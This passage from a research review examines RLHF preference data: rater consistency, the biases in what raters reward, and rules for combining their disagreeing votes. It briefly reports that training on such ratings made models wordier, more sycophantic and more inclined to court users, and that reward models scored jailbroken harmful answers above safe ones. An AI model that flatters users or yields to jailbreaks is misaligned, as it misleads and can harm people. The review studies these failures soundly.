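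### Whose judgements a model rater matches

Model raters may agree closely with people only because the test cases are easy. Kundu and colleagues tested their reward models on 500 questions about harm for which four crowdworkers had all chosen the same response. This makes the correct answers more reliable but excludes questions on which people disagree. Constitutional AI's test of 438 comparisons used pairs written by Anthropic's researchers, so it measured whether models agreed with Anthropic's view of the better response.

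Neither test could show whether a model agrees more with younger people than older ones, or with liberals than conservatives. That would require disputed pairs judged by enough members of each group to estimate the group's majority view. A developer would also have to compare how often the model agrees with each group to how often the group's members agree with one another. If members of a group agree with each other only 65% of the time, a model rater that agrees with them 65% of the time does as well as another member would.

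Telling the model to judge as a member of a particular group may not help much, since demographic profiles hardly improved predictions of individual judgements in Wang and colleagues' study.

### What a published constitution shows about training

Outsiders can read a published constitution to learn what its developer says it wants, but they need further evidence to know how the document affected a model. Huang and colleagues used a constitution published by Anthropic as their standard version, and they say the company used it to fine-tune its Claude models. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that training draws one principle at a time, so it applies each principle many times but never the whole list together.

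Outsiders still can't infer a product's behaviour from this. Claude Instant 1.2 had the same size and pretraining data as Huang's two models, but its product features could have affected its responses, so the researchers used it only to check that their training had worked normally. The comparison between their own two models is stronger evidence that a constitution matters, because only the constitution differed, but it measures the effect of the document as a whole.

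Less is known about how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated this. Huang and colleagues quoted principles from the public constitution to both models. The public model tended to agree with them, while the standard model tended to object. This agreement doesn't show that the public model follows the principles, because a model can agree with a principle about accuracy and still make up facts.

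Developers could learn more by removing one principle at a time and retraining, though a long constitution would require many training runs. Analyzing the labels would take less computation. Coyne describes a method called Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model infers principles from raters' recorded choices. Applied to a model rater's choices, it could show which principles the rater seems to follow when principles conflict, and developers could compare these with the published list.

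## How well a rating records what a person prefers

Developers often check model raters against human choices, so those checks depend on what the choices record. Suppose four people compare the two responses about the father who drives at night, and all four pick A, the calm talk, as more helpful. The dataset records four identical votes, even though the raters chose A for different reasons. One has no view and clicks A because it is on the left. Another had no view until she read B, imagined someone reporting her own father to the licensing authority, and disliked the idea. A third takes "helpful" to mean "kind". The fourth has believed for years that family members should persuade rather than coerce each other.

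Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers have put a lot of work into learning from raters' votes but very little into finding out why raters vote as they do.

### Four sources of the same vote

Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. It is a real preference, but it can depend on wording. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about 10% mortality.

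| Behind the vote | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Show the same item again later | The answer changes almost at random |
| An opinion formed during the task | Reword the item but keep its meaning | The answer changes with the wording |
| A different reading of the criterion | Interview raters, or compare how groups answer related questions | Answers are steady, but raters were judging different things |
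| A stable preference | Repeat and reword the item, and observe what the person does elsewhere | The answer stays the same and fits the person's behaviour |

Showing a rater the same item twice is a weak test of whether they have a real preference. If a rater picks A with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% for a rater with no opinion and only 62.5% for one who picks A three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the second rater as having a weak but real preference. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. With 20, the margin of error on the share of matching answers is about 22 percentage points, so the test can identify only very erratic raters.

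Weak preferences seem to be less stable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on choices marked "much better".

Raters can understand the same question differently, and repeating or rewording it does not reveal this. One rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative" and always pick the more detailed response, while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" and picks the warmer one. Both pass the consistency checks, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

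*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a related task in which people scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again later, in reverse order, nobody changed their score by more than one point. But they agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form).

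Interviews can reveal such differences. So can differential item functioning analysis, which looks for questions that members of two groups answer differently even when they give similar answers to the other questions about the same quality.

### Scoring the same reply twice

Most preference datasets rarely show a rater the same item twice. PRISM contains some repeats because participants wrote their own messages and sometimes received the same reply to the same text more than once. One participant wrote "Hello" and gave the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

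Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same message. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, where the participant had no real opinion to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, where the participant formed an opinion while rating. In one of those 14, a participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. They attributed four cases to carelessness or confusion, including one in which the model had only repeated the user's message and the participant gave it scores of 47 and 1. They counted only one case as a real but unsettled opinion.

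The researchers sorted these cases using their own view of what people can have opinions about. They generally called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that group. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are.

Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. After the opening message, PRISM participants scored two replies from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a reply that refers to earlier investing tips received scores of 100 and 50. The reply is so specific that the two copies probably appeared side by side, and the participant may have scored one lower just to choose the other.

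The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) of repeated or nearly repeated items, but also that the rate for the typical participant was 56%. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 55% across about 44,000 pairs. PRISM's opening messages alone provide at least 40,000 pairs of different answers to the same message. If the 44,000 pairs include these, many of the "inconsistencies" are people rightly giving different scores to different answers.

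Even a real change in a response's score does not always change what a model learns. Raters might give a plain greeting 50 when they see it beside a warmer reply and 100 when they see it beside a rude one, but DPO would use only the order of the responses within each set.

### Consistency in harm ratings

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to look for prompts with similar meanings. They found only seven pairs, even with a similarity threshold of 0.7, lower than the 0.9 they had used for PRISM.

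In the three pairs of prompts judged equivalent, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. In the four pairs where one prompt seemed clearly worse, people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

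One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the decisions are debatable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one version asks for detailed steps, while the other doesn't and rules out exploiting the weaknesses. Yet in a pair about self-injury, the researchers treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a good reason for a lower rating. The two versions of a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives produced large differences in only 5% of cases.

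Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters are more permissive. They measured consistency by taking the variance of each rater's scores on a theme, such as child safety, and dividing it by the variance expected for the same number of randomly chosen prompts. They counted raters with lower ratios as more consistent, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half.

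However, this ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their own judgements. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm. Suppose a theme has five prompts that run from mild to appalling. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 has a variance of 724, while a rater who gives each of them about 92 has a variance near zero. If both raters' scores on random prompts have a variance of 900, their ratios are about 0.8 and zero. The rater who distinguished between the prompts counts as less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next week. Some strict raters may therefore look consistent only because they rate everything on a theme as very harmful.

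The researchers then simulated a developer who asks five raters about each prompt and labels it by whether most of them rate its harm above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters changes this label for 18.6% of prompts. But their appendix gives 17 changed labels when only the more consistent half vote and 11 when only the less consistent half do. Together, these make up about 18.6% of the 150 prompts, so the effect of removing the less consistent raters may be nearer 11% (17 of 150). It would probably be smaller still in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels.

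Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement in their data as meaningful. Raters' characteristics, such as their education and experience of online abuse, explained 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of characteristics. This is evidence that some of the disagreement is systematic. But unless raters rate the same items again, nobody can tell how much of the remaining variation reflects stable personal opinion and how much would change on another day.

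### Whether errors average out

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also discuss the objection that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty.

They reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. A developer should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, but should ask a better question when answers depend on how the question is worded. They add that errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out, and cite the 13-point gap as evidence of such errors.

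The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose 60% of raters have an opinion and favour A over B by four to one, while the other 40% have none. If the raters without an opinion choose at random, A wins 68% of the votes. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A stays ahead, and a model that estimates raters' reliability could recover much of the difference. If they all choose B because it is longer, A wins only 48%, and training favours B. Asking these raters again would not expose them, because they would choose B for its length again.

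There is good evidence that random errors can average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing adverts in chatbot responses, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a bias shared by most raters would appear in both halves, so this result doesn't rule out such a bias.

PRISM's ratings are noisy, but they also contain enough information about people's preferences to train a model. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the ratings with DPO and invited participants back two years after the original study. In blind conversations, the 530 who returned preferred the trained model to the same model without DPO. Random ratings could not reliably produce this result. Adapting the model to each person's own ratings added little.

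### What people say they want

Before talking to any chatbot, PRISM participants rated how important it was that a model be factual, safe, helpful and so on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants then gave to 29,347 responses. Each person scored several responses to the same message, so the researchers could hold the person and the message constant and estimate how each feature of a response related to its score. The table shows how much higher or lower a response scored when it had one standard deviation more of a feature.

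| Feature | Difference in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

The survey had no questions about length, formatting or refusals. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, yet cautious phrases made almost no difference to the scores they gave. The researchers chose a textual feature to represent each of seven such qualities. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them did not respond more strongly to its feature.

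Counting cautious phrases is a poor way to measure safety, and responses with more of them did not strike participants as safer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on how other participants had perceived each model. With this measure, people's stated priorities matched their ratings better. People who prioritized a quality tended to score responses higher if they came from models that others saw as strong on that quality. The weaker match found by measuring wording therefore does not mean that people misunderstand their own priorities.

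Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Sometimes they may have been right, because the models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and an extra sentence may be useful in so short a reply. The study was observational and did not independently check the facts, so it cannot distinguish a preference for length from a preference for the information that comes with it.

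People's comments on particular conversations gave better information about length. Chen and colleagues used software to search participants' written feedback for requests, and found that 24% had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. Although the software missed most of the indirect requests, participants whom it identified as having asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in later conversations. A developer who wants to know how long responses should be can therefore learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

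### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters' choices can also reflect qualities that nobody asked them to judge, perhaps including how familiar the text is. In studies published in 2024 and summarised by Chen and colleagues, models built to imitate human judgements favoured longer responses (Singhal et al.), people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were (Hosking et al.), and people preferred responses that agreed with the user (Sharma et al.).

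A rating can fail to record what the rater wanted when a wrong answer sounds more confident than a right one. For example, a rater might be asked which of two answers about a medicine is more accurate, where one confidently gives the wrong dose and the other gives the right dose but advises checking the label. A rater who wants accuracy can still pick the first by mistake because it sounds certain. Training on many such choices rewards the model for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

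A preference for agreement is harder to interpret, because people may enjoy being agreed with. In the PRISM-X experiment, models trained on such preferences became wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues report that people reward these traits in short conversations, and warn that the traits could do harm over longer periods. Their experiment took participants an average of 52 minutes, so it could not measure such harm.

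The increase in length is striking because the original responses were meant to be so short. Participants had preferred longer replies mostly among replies of a few dozen words, and training seems to have extended that preference beyond that range. They also liked the result, so a retest would not have revealed the problem. As with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, ratings can accurately record what people like in the moment without showing what they would choose after experiencing the consequences.

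### Interventions on raters

Answers depend partly on how the developer asks for them, so changing the instructions or the interface can change the data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short sections of two routes.

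A section of a route that collects a coin while heading away from the destination can earn more points than one that heads straight there, even though it reflects a worse decision. People who judge by the points earned so far would choose it, but people who judge by the quality of the decisions would not. A learning algorithm has to assume that people judge in one of these ways, and it will draw wrong conclusions from the choices of people who judge in the other. Researchers therefore tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumption.

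| Intervention | People per condition | Change in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Display the points, or the cost of poor decisions | 39 to 43 | Significant shift towards either basis |
| Teach people to calculate one of these | 10 | Significant shift towards either basis |
| Teach them in one game, then test them in another | 10 | Significant shift towards points only |
| Change the question | 9 | Small shift, significant for points only |

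The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were which path had "better immediate outcomes" and which reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage people to judge on one basis significantly shifted their choices towards a different one.

In most cases, the algorithm learned a better reward from the altered choices. But when people were taught to judge by points, their choices changed as intended, yet the algorithm did worse than with the control group's choices.

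These results come from small groups playing a game. The distinction between the two bases mostly disappears when a rater judges a single chatbot response, but it could matter in a longer conversation, where a reply that pleases the user now may lead to worse advice later.

The researchers had taught participants what counted as success in the game, so they could check whether an intervention helped the algorithm recover it. Preference data for language models usually lack such a standard. For example, there is no scoring rule for deciding whether the user should take away the father's keys.

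Without such a rule, an intervention improves measurement if it helps raters apply a standard they already hold. Giving them time and sources to check a medicine dose does this, because a rater who wants the accurate answer would want to know that the confident one is wrong. A "no preference" button can also help, because people without an opinion don't have to choose a response. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". However, hurried raters might also use the button to skip difficult comparisons.

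Asking "Which response better respects the father's independence?" would probably also make raters more consistent, but by telling them which consideration to put first. Greater consistency is therefore not enough to show that a new question measures people's preferences better. A developer could also show raters their answers to both versions of the question and ask which they stand by.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. If the 13-point gap in harm ratings arises because the "consistent" half hold stricter views, rather than because they rate more carefully, keeping only that half makes the standard of harm stricter without anyone deciding that it should be.

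In Coyne's terms, a developer can reasonably steer raters' answers when the raters are extending the developer's judgement, but not when they are providing evidence of public opinion or have the authority to decide.

Raters sometimes use their answers to steer the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A woman who would take away her own father's car keys might still vote against a chatbot response that tells strangers to do the same. If the developer asks only which response is better, it cannot tell whether her vote reflects what she would do in her own family or how she thinks chatbots should behave.

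## How disagreeing ratings are combined

Even raters who answer carefully and hold stable preferences disagree, so a developer who trains one model for everyone has to aggregate their judgements into a single training signal. A developer with several ratings of the same pair of responses can choose a rule for this, such as taking the majority's answer. But most preference datasets have only one rater per prompt, so the aggregation happens inside the reward model, by fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices.

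### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative pool of raters to judge the advice about the father who drives at night. Response A, the calm talk, appeals to 70% of them, and 30% prefer B, taking his keys. As before, this split puts A's reward 0.85 above B's. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the trained model's odds of A against B are

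exp(0.85/β) = (7/3)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the divergence penalty. With β = 0.1, this is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. Three raters in ten wanted B, but users would see it about twice in 10,000 replies. The table shows how often the trained model would give A for majorities of different sizes.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
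| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

Training has this effect because it maximises the average reward, which always rises when probability moves from B to A. Only the divergence penalty limits this shift.

A developer could keep the minority's response by raising β. If β = 1 and the starting model gives two responses equally often, the trained model gives each one as often as raters prefer it. But the same β usually applies to every prompt, and a penalty that strong also preserves the starting model's mistakes. If the starting model answers a question correctly half the time and 90% of raters prefer the correct answer, the trained model would still be wrong 10% of the time.

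Matching the raters' proportions would also satisfy fewer people than always giving A. Suppose users are satisfied only when they get the response they prefer, and the model can't tell who is asking. Always giving A satisfies 70% of them. Giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. But if the model always gives A, the other 30% never get what they want, which matters more if the same people are in the minority on many prompts. Ali and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues on preference collapse, the extreme case in which training disregards minority preferences altogether.

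### How one reward ranks several responses

Training favours the response that most people prefer when there are only two, but it may not when there are three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is information the model isn't given, such as who the rater is.

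If raters compare every pair of responses equally often and the reward model can give any response any score, the model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in the voting rule of the same name. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who would choose it over an alternative, averaged across all the alternatives. These conditions don't fully hold in practice, so real reward models' rankings only resemble a ranking by Borda count.

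Suppose the developer adds response C, which asks whether the father's driving is unsafe, and recruits a different pool of raters. Of these raters, 60% have a parent who has already had accidents, and 40% have a parent who is only starting to find night driving difficult. The table shows how much each group would benefit from each response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters always choose the response that benefits them more.

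| Response | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calm talk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 70% |
| B: take the keys | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 60% |
| C: question the plan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 20% |

B has the highest average benefit, and 60% of raters choose it over either alternative. But A has the highest Borda count, because 40% of raters choose it over B and all of them choose it over C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices puts A's reward about 0.3 above B's. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either response, the trained model would give A about 21 times as often as B, even though most raters prefer B.

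Nobody ranked C first, yet B would have won if the developer had left C out. Including or leaving out one candidate response can therefore decide which of two others a model learns to give.

Raters in the larger group could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to A, A's Borda count would fall to 40% and B would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for giving voters an incentive to lie.

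A different formula cannot fully solve the problem, because these choices don't show how much people benefit. Suppose the smaller group would get a benefit of 1.0 from A and none from B. Everyone would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average benefit, at 0.70 compared with 0.60 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank responses by average benefit.

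The ranking does match average benefit if raters differ only by random noise that affects every response in the same way. It tends to go wrong when a minority cares much more than everyone else. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which saves the majority a little time but could deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college. But the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

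### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far a model trained on aggregated ratings can fall short of the best possible model. Distortion is the highest average benefit a model could provide, divided by the average benefit the trained model provides. In the example with three responses, a model that always gives A has a distortion of 0.72/0.50, or 1.44. A method's distortion is the highest distortion it produces across all possible populations.

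Unlike the raters in that example, people in this analysis sometimes choose the response that benefits them less. Someone picks the better of two responses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−kd)), where d is the difference in benefit and k sets how reliably people choose. (The paper writes k as β, but it has nothing to do with the divergence penalty.) Choices now carry some information about how much people care, since they are less consistent when little is at stake. It isn't enough, however. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

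(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. With k = 5, people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. Even with unlimited raters, then, a developer might get only 40% of the benefit that was possible.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. With k = 5, suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one response and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from that response and 0.1 from each of the others. The 20% almost always choose their favourite, while the 80% choose against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Every comparison therefore splits almost evenly, and the favourite looks no better than the rest, although its average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. This happens because caring ten times as much about a choice gives someone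 less than ten times the influence on the result.

Standard training with a reward model can do much worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large. With this penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

Gölz and colleagues show this with a case in which raters mostly judge responses that the starting model rarely writes. The responses are X, Y and Z, and k is again 5. For 97% of people, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth nothing. The other 3% benefit only from Y. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, which easily beats both X and Y, but Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z and X wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X. If the starting model almost never writes Z and training must keep it close to where it started, training can only shift it between X and Y, and it shifts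 towards Y. X has more than six times the average benefit of Y, and about 71% of people would choose X over Y, but raters hardly ever compared the two.

In this case, aggregation favours a tiny minority over everyone else. This happens because the responses that raters compare differ from those that the model writes, which is another reason to collect on-policy data. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can still grow exponentially when the two match.

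Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model, does better. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat, on average, in raters' comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, whichever pairs raters compare. In the example about the father, it would choose B, which beats each alternative.

These results describe worst-case populations, so they don't show how much benefit ordinary chatbots lose. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, while a real reward model is trained on many prompts at once. But the same reasoning applies to Arena's public rankings, because Arena also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes of very different people. The top-ranked chatbot may therefore not be the one that benefits users most on average.

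### Keeping or removing disagreement

A developer who has several ratings of the same response can combine them before training. In a study of gender-related prompts, Ali and colleagues had an average of 3.1 people rate each response on a five-point scale. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, then trained and scored the same seven models on each version.

| Rule | What training uses | Fall in toxicity |
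|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that everyone rated the same | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority views.

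However, the datasets differed in size, and the researchers report no comparison that corrects for this. The 1,761 responses had 5,475 toxicity ratings, so any rule that gives each response one label removes about two-thirds of the labels. Full consensus removes far more, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses and only about 260 responses probably remained. The poor result for full consensus may largely reflect this loss of data.

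Averaging may have done so much better than majority voting because of how majority voting handles ties. Dataset size does not explain the difference, since both rules give each response one label. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and two people who disagree always produce a tie. Majority voting then picks one of the ratings at random, so it is unsurprising that its results were similar to those of random selection. An average uses everyone's rating and is less affected by one careless answer.

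Averaging hides disagreement as thoroughly as a majority vote does, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, just as three ratings of 3 do. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment supports using all the ratings more than it supports keeping them separate. It also does not show whether any rule served minorities better, because it measured toxicity by a single standard and did not ask raters which model they preferred.

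The researchers also compared scales with different numbers of points. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The amount of data probably differed here too, because the two-point version left out neutral ratings and coarser scales produce more ties between responses. DPO can't learn from ties because it needs one response to be rated above the other. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging ratings from the original five points, so their results show the effect of simplifying existing ratings. People might answer differently if they saw only two options.

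Combining judgements of different qualities also made training less effective at reducing toxicity. When the researchers pooled pairs based on toxicity with pairs based on emotional awareness, toxicity fell by only 0.159, while emotional awareness improved about as much as when they trained on that quality alone.

### Giving each response a range of scores

A reward model can record disagreement if it predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, every response has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the model is trained to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under

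P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%, so the model can represent a response that divides people. A single split vote doesn't determine the spread, because a 70% share for A fits both a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 1.05 with a combined spread of 2. Estimating the gap and the spread separately requires data on how the same responses do against others.

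The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without giving the model the question each rater had answered. Differences between responses accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure on the mixed data showed that the model was missing information that affected the ratings.

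They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second distributional model, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, did so for 32%. When the researchers instead judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, the rate fell to 13%. This cautious version correctly predicted raters' choices about helpfulness 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

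The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Judging a response by the bottom of its range could also make a chatbot bland. On a bell curve, the cutoff for the bottom 1% is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, while a dull response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores −0.70 and ranks higher. Preferring the dull response makes sense if the other response's wide spread comes from raters who noticed a danger, but less sense if it comes from people who dislike any mention of religion.

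### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can choose the model that is best for whichever group does worst:

maximise: the lowest average reward of any group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes this approach. In the example with three responses, it would choose A, which gives both groups a benefit of 0.5. B would give the larger group 1.0 but leave the smaller one with 0.3. Protecting the smaller group therefore lowers the average benefit from 0.72 to 0.50.

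The loss in overall satisfaction can be greater when two groups want opposite things. If each group is satisfied only by its own response, the worse-off group does best when the model gives each response half the time, whether the smaller group makes up 30% of users or 1%. With a 1% minority, overall satisfaction would fall from 99% to 50%. A developer therefore needs a good reason for counting people as a group, since anyone who gets their group counted has a large effect on the model.

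A related approach, group-robust optimisation, minimises the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, not how much the group benefits. If members of one group choose at random, their average loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. A group that splits 90% to 10% on every pair of responses can reach a loss of about 0.33. Training would therefore keep concentrating on the random group, although nothing could be learned from it.

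Protecting the worst-off group also guarantees little about how well the other groups do. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, that every group does well compared with the best result a single fixed mix of responses could give it.

### Different responses for different people

They propose letting the model respond differently to different groups. In the example about the father, it could give B to people whose parent has had accidents and A to everyone else, for an average benefit of 0.80. No single response can match that average, and neither group has to accept a worse response.

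People belong to several groups at once, which makes this harder. With ten overlapping groups there can be 1,024 combinations of memberships, and most would have too few raters to learn from. The method by Brodkey and colleagues learns one mix of responses for each group rather than for each combination. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes, and training adjusts the weights along with the mixes. The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, the method needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as it would for a single group containing everyone.

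The first test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and the others included coffee experts, parents and people who work from home. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst, so lower is better. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one.

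| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning raised the average benefit but gave the worst-off group less than a randomly chosen coffee would have. Learning a separate mix for each group left the worst-off group only slightly better off than random choice would have. The gain was larger in the test with answers, but this is weaker evidence about people because a language model simulated all the raters. Neither test involved training a language model, which has to choose among countless possible responses.

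The method also requires information about which groups a user belongs to when the chatbot responds. Users may not want to share this, and the chatbot may guess wrong. Even correct information helps only if it predicts what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the limit that Gölz and colleagues found. Demographic groups may often be close to that case, since Wang and colleagues found that a rater's profile barely improved predictions of individual judgements. The chatbot could ask whether a user's parent has had an accident, which is much more informative here than the user's age.

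A developer can also learn a separate reward for each person, but most people rate too few responses for this to work well. Kirk and colleagues adapted a model to each returning participant's own PRISM ratings, but this was little better than training on everyone's ratings together.

### When disagreement should not count

All these ways of protecting minorities can also protect mistakes. Suppose 70% of raters choose a response with the correct dose of a medicine, and 30% choose one with a wrong dose because it sounds more confident. Users then need the model to amplify the majority. A model that reflected the raters' proportions would give the wrong dose three times in ten, and a personalised model would give it to the people most likely to believe it.

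How a developer should combine ratings therefore depends on why raters disagree. According to Coyne, developers can use the majority answer for a question of fact, but should keep the full split of opinion for a question about a community's standards. Most datasets do not record which kind of question a comparison involves, and many comparisons involve both. The father's case, for example, combines the factual question of whether he can still see well enough to drive at night with the non-factual question of whether his family should overrule him.

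Some disagreements are also about limits that a developer would not want any group to set for itself. Arena's voters, for example, favour compliance with harmful requests, which might harm people who are not users. A developer can first set a limit on harm, as in Safe RLHF, and then combine preferences only among the responses that meet it. But people also disagree about what is harmful. Anyone who considers response B abusive would want to rule it out, which would deprive people whose parents have had accidents of the advice that benefits them most.

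Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements when no answer is correct and only one can apply to everyone. People who lose a vote can still have a reason to accept the result, particularly if they vote on many issues and expect to be in the majority on some. That reason is much weaker for people in the minority on nearly every prompt.

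## What happens to users whom the data leave out

Raters who are always outvoted still appear in the data, but many users are not represented, because nobody who writes or thinks as they do took part or because the prompts never covered what they ask about.

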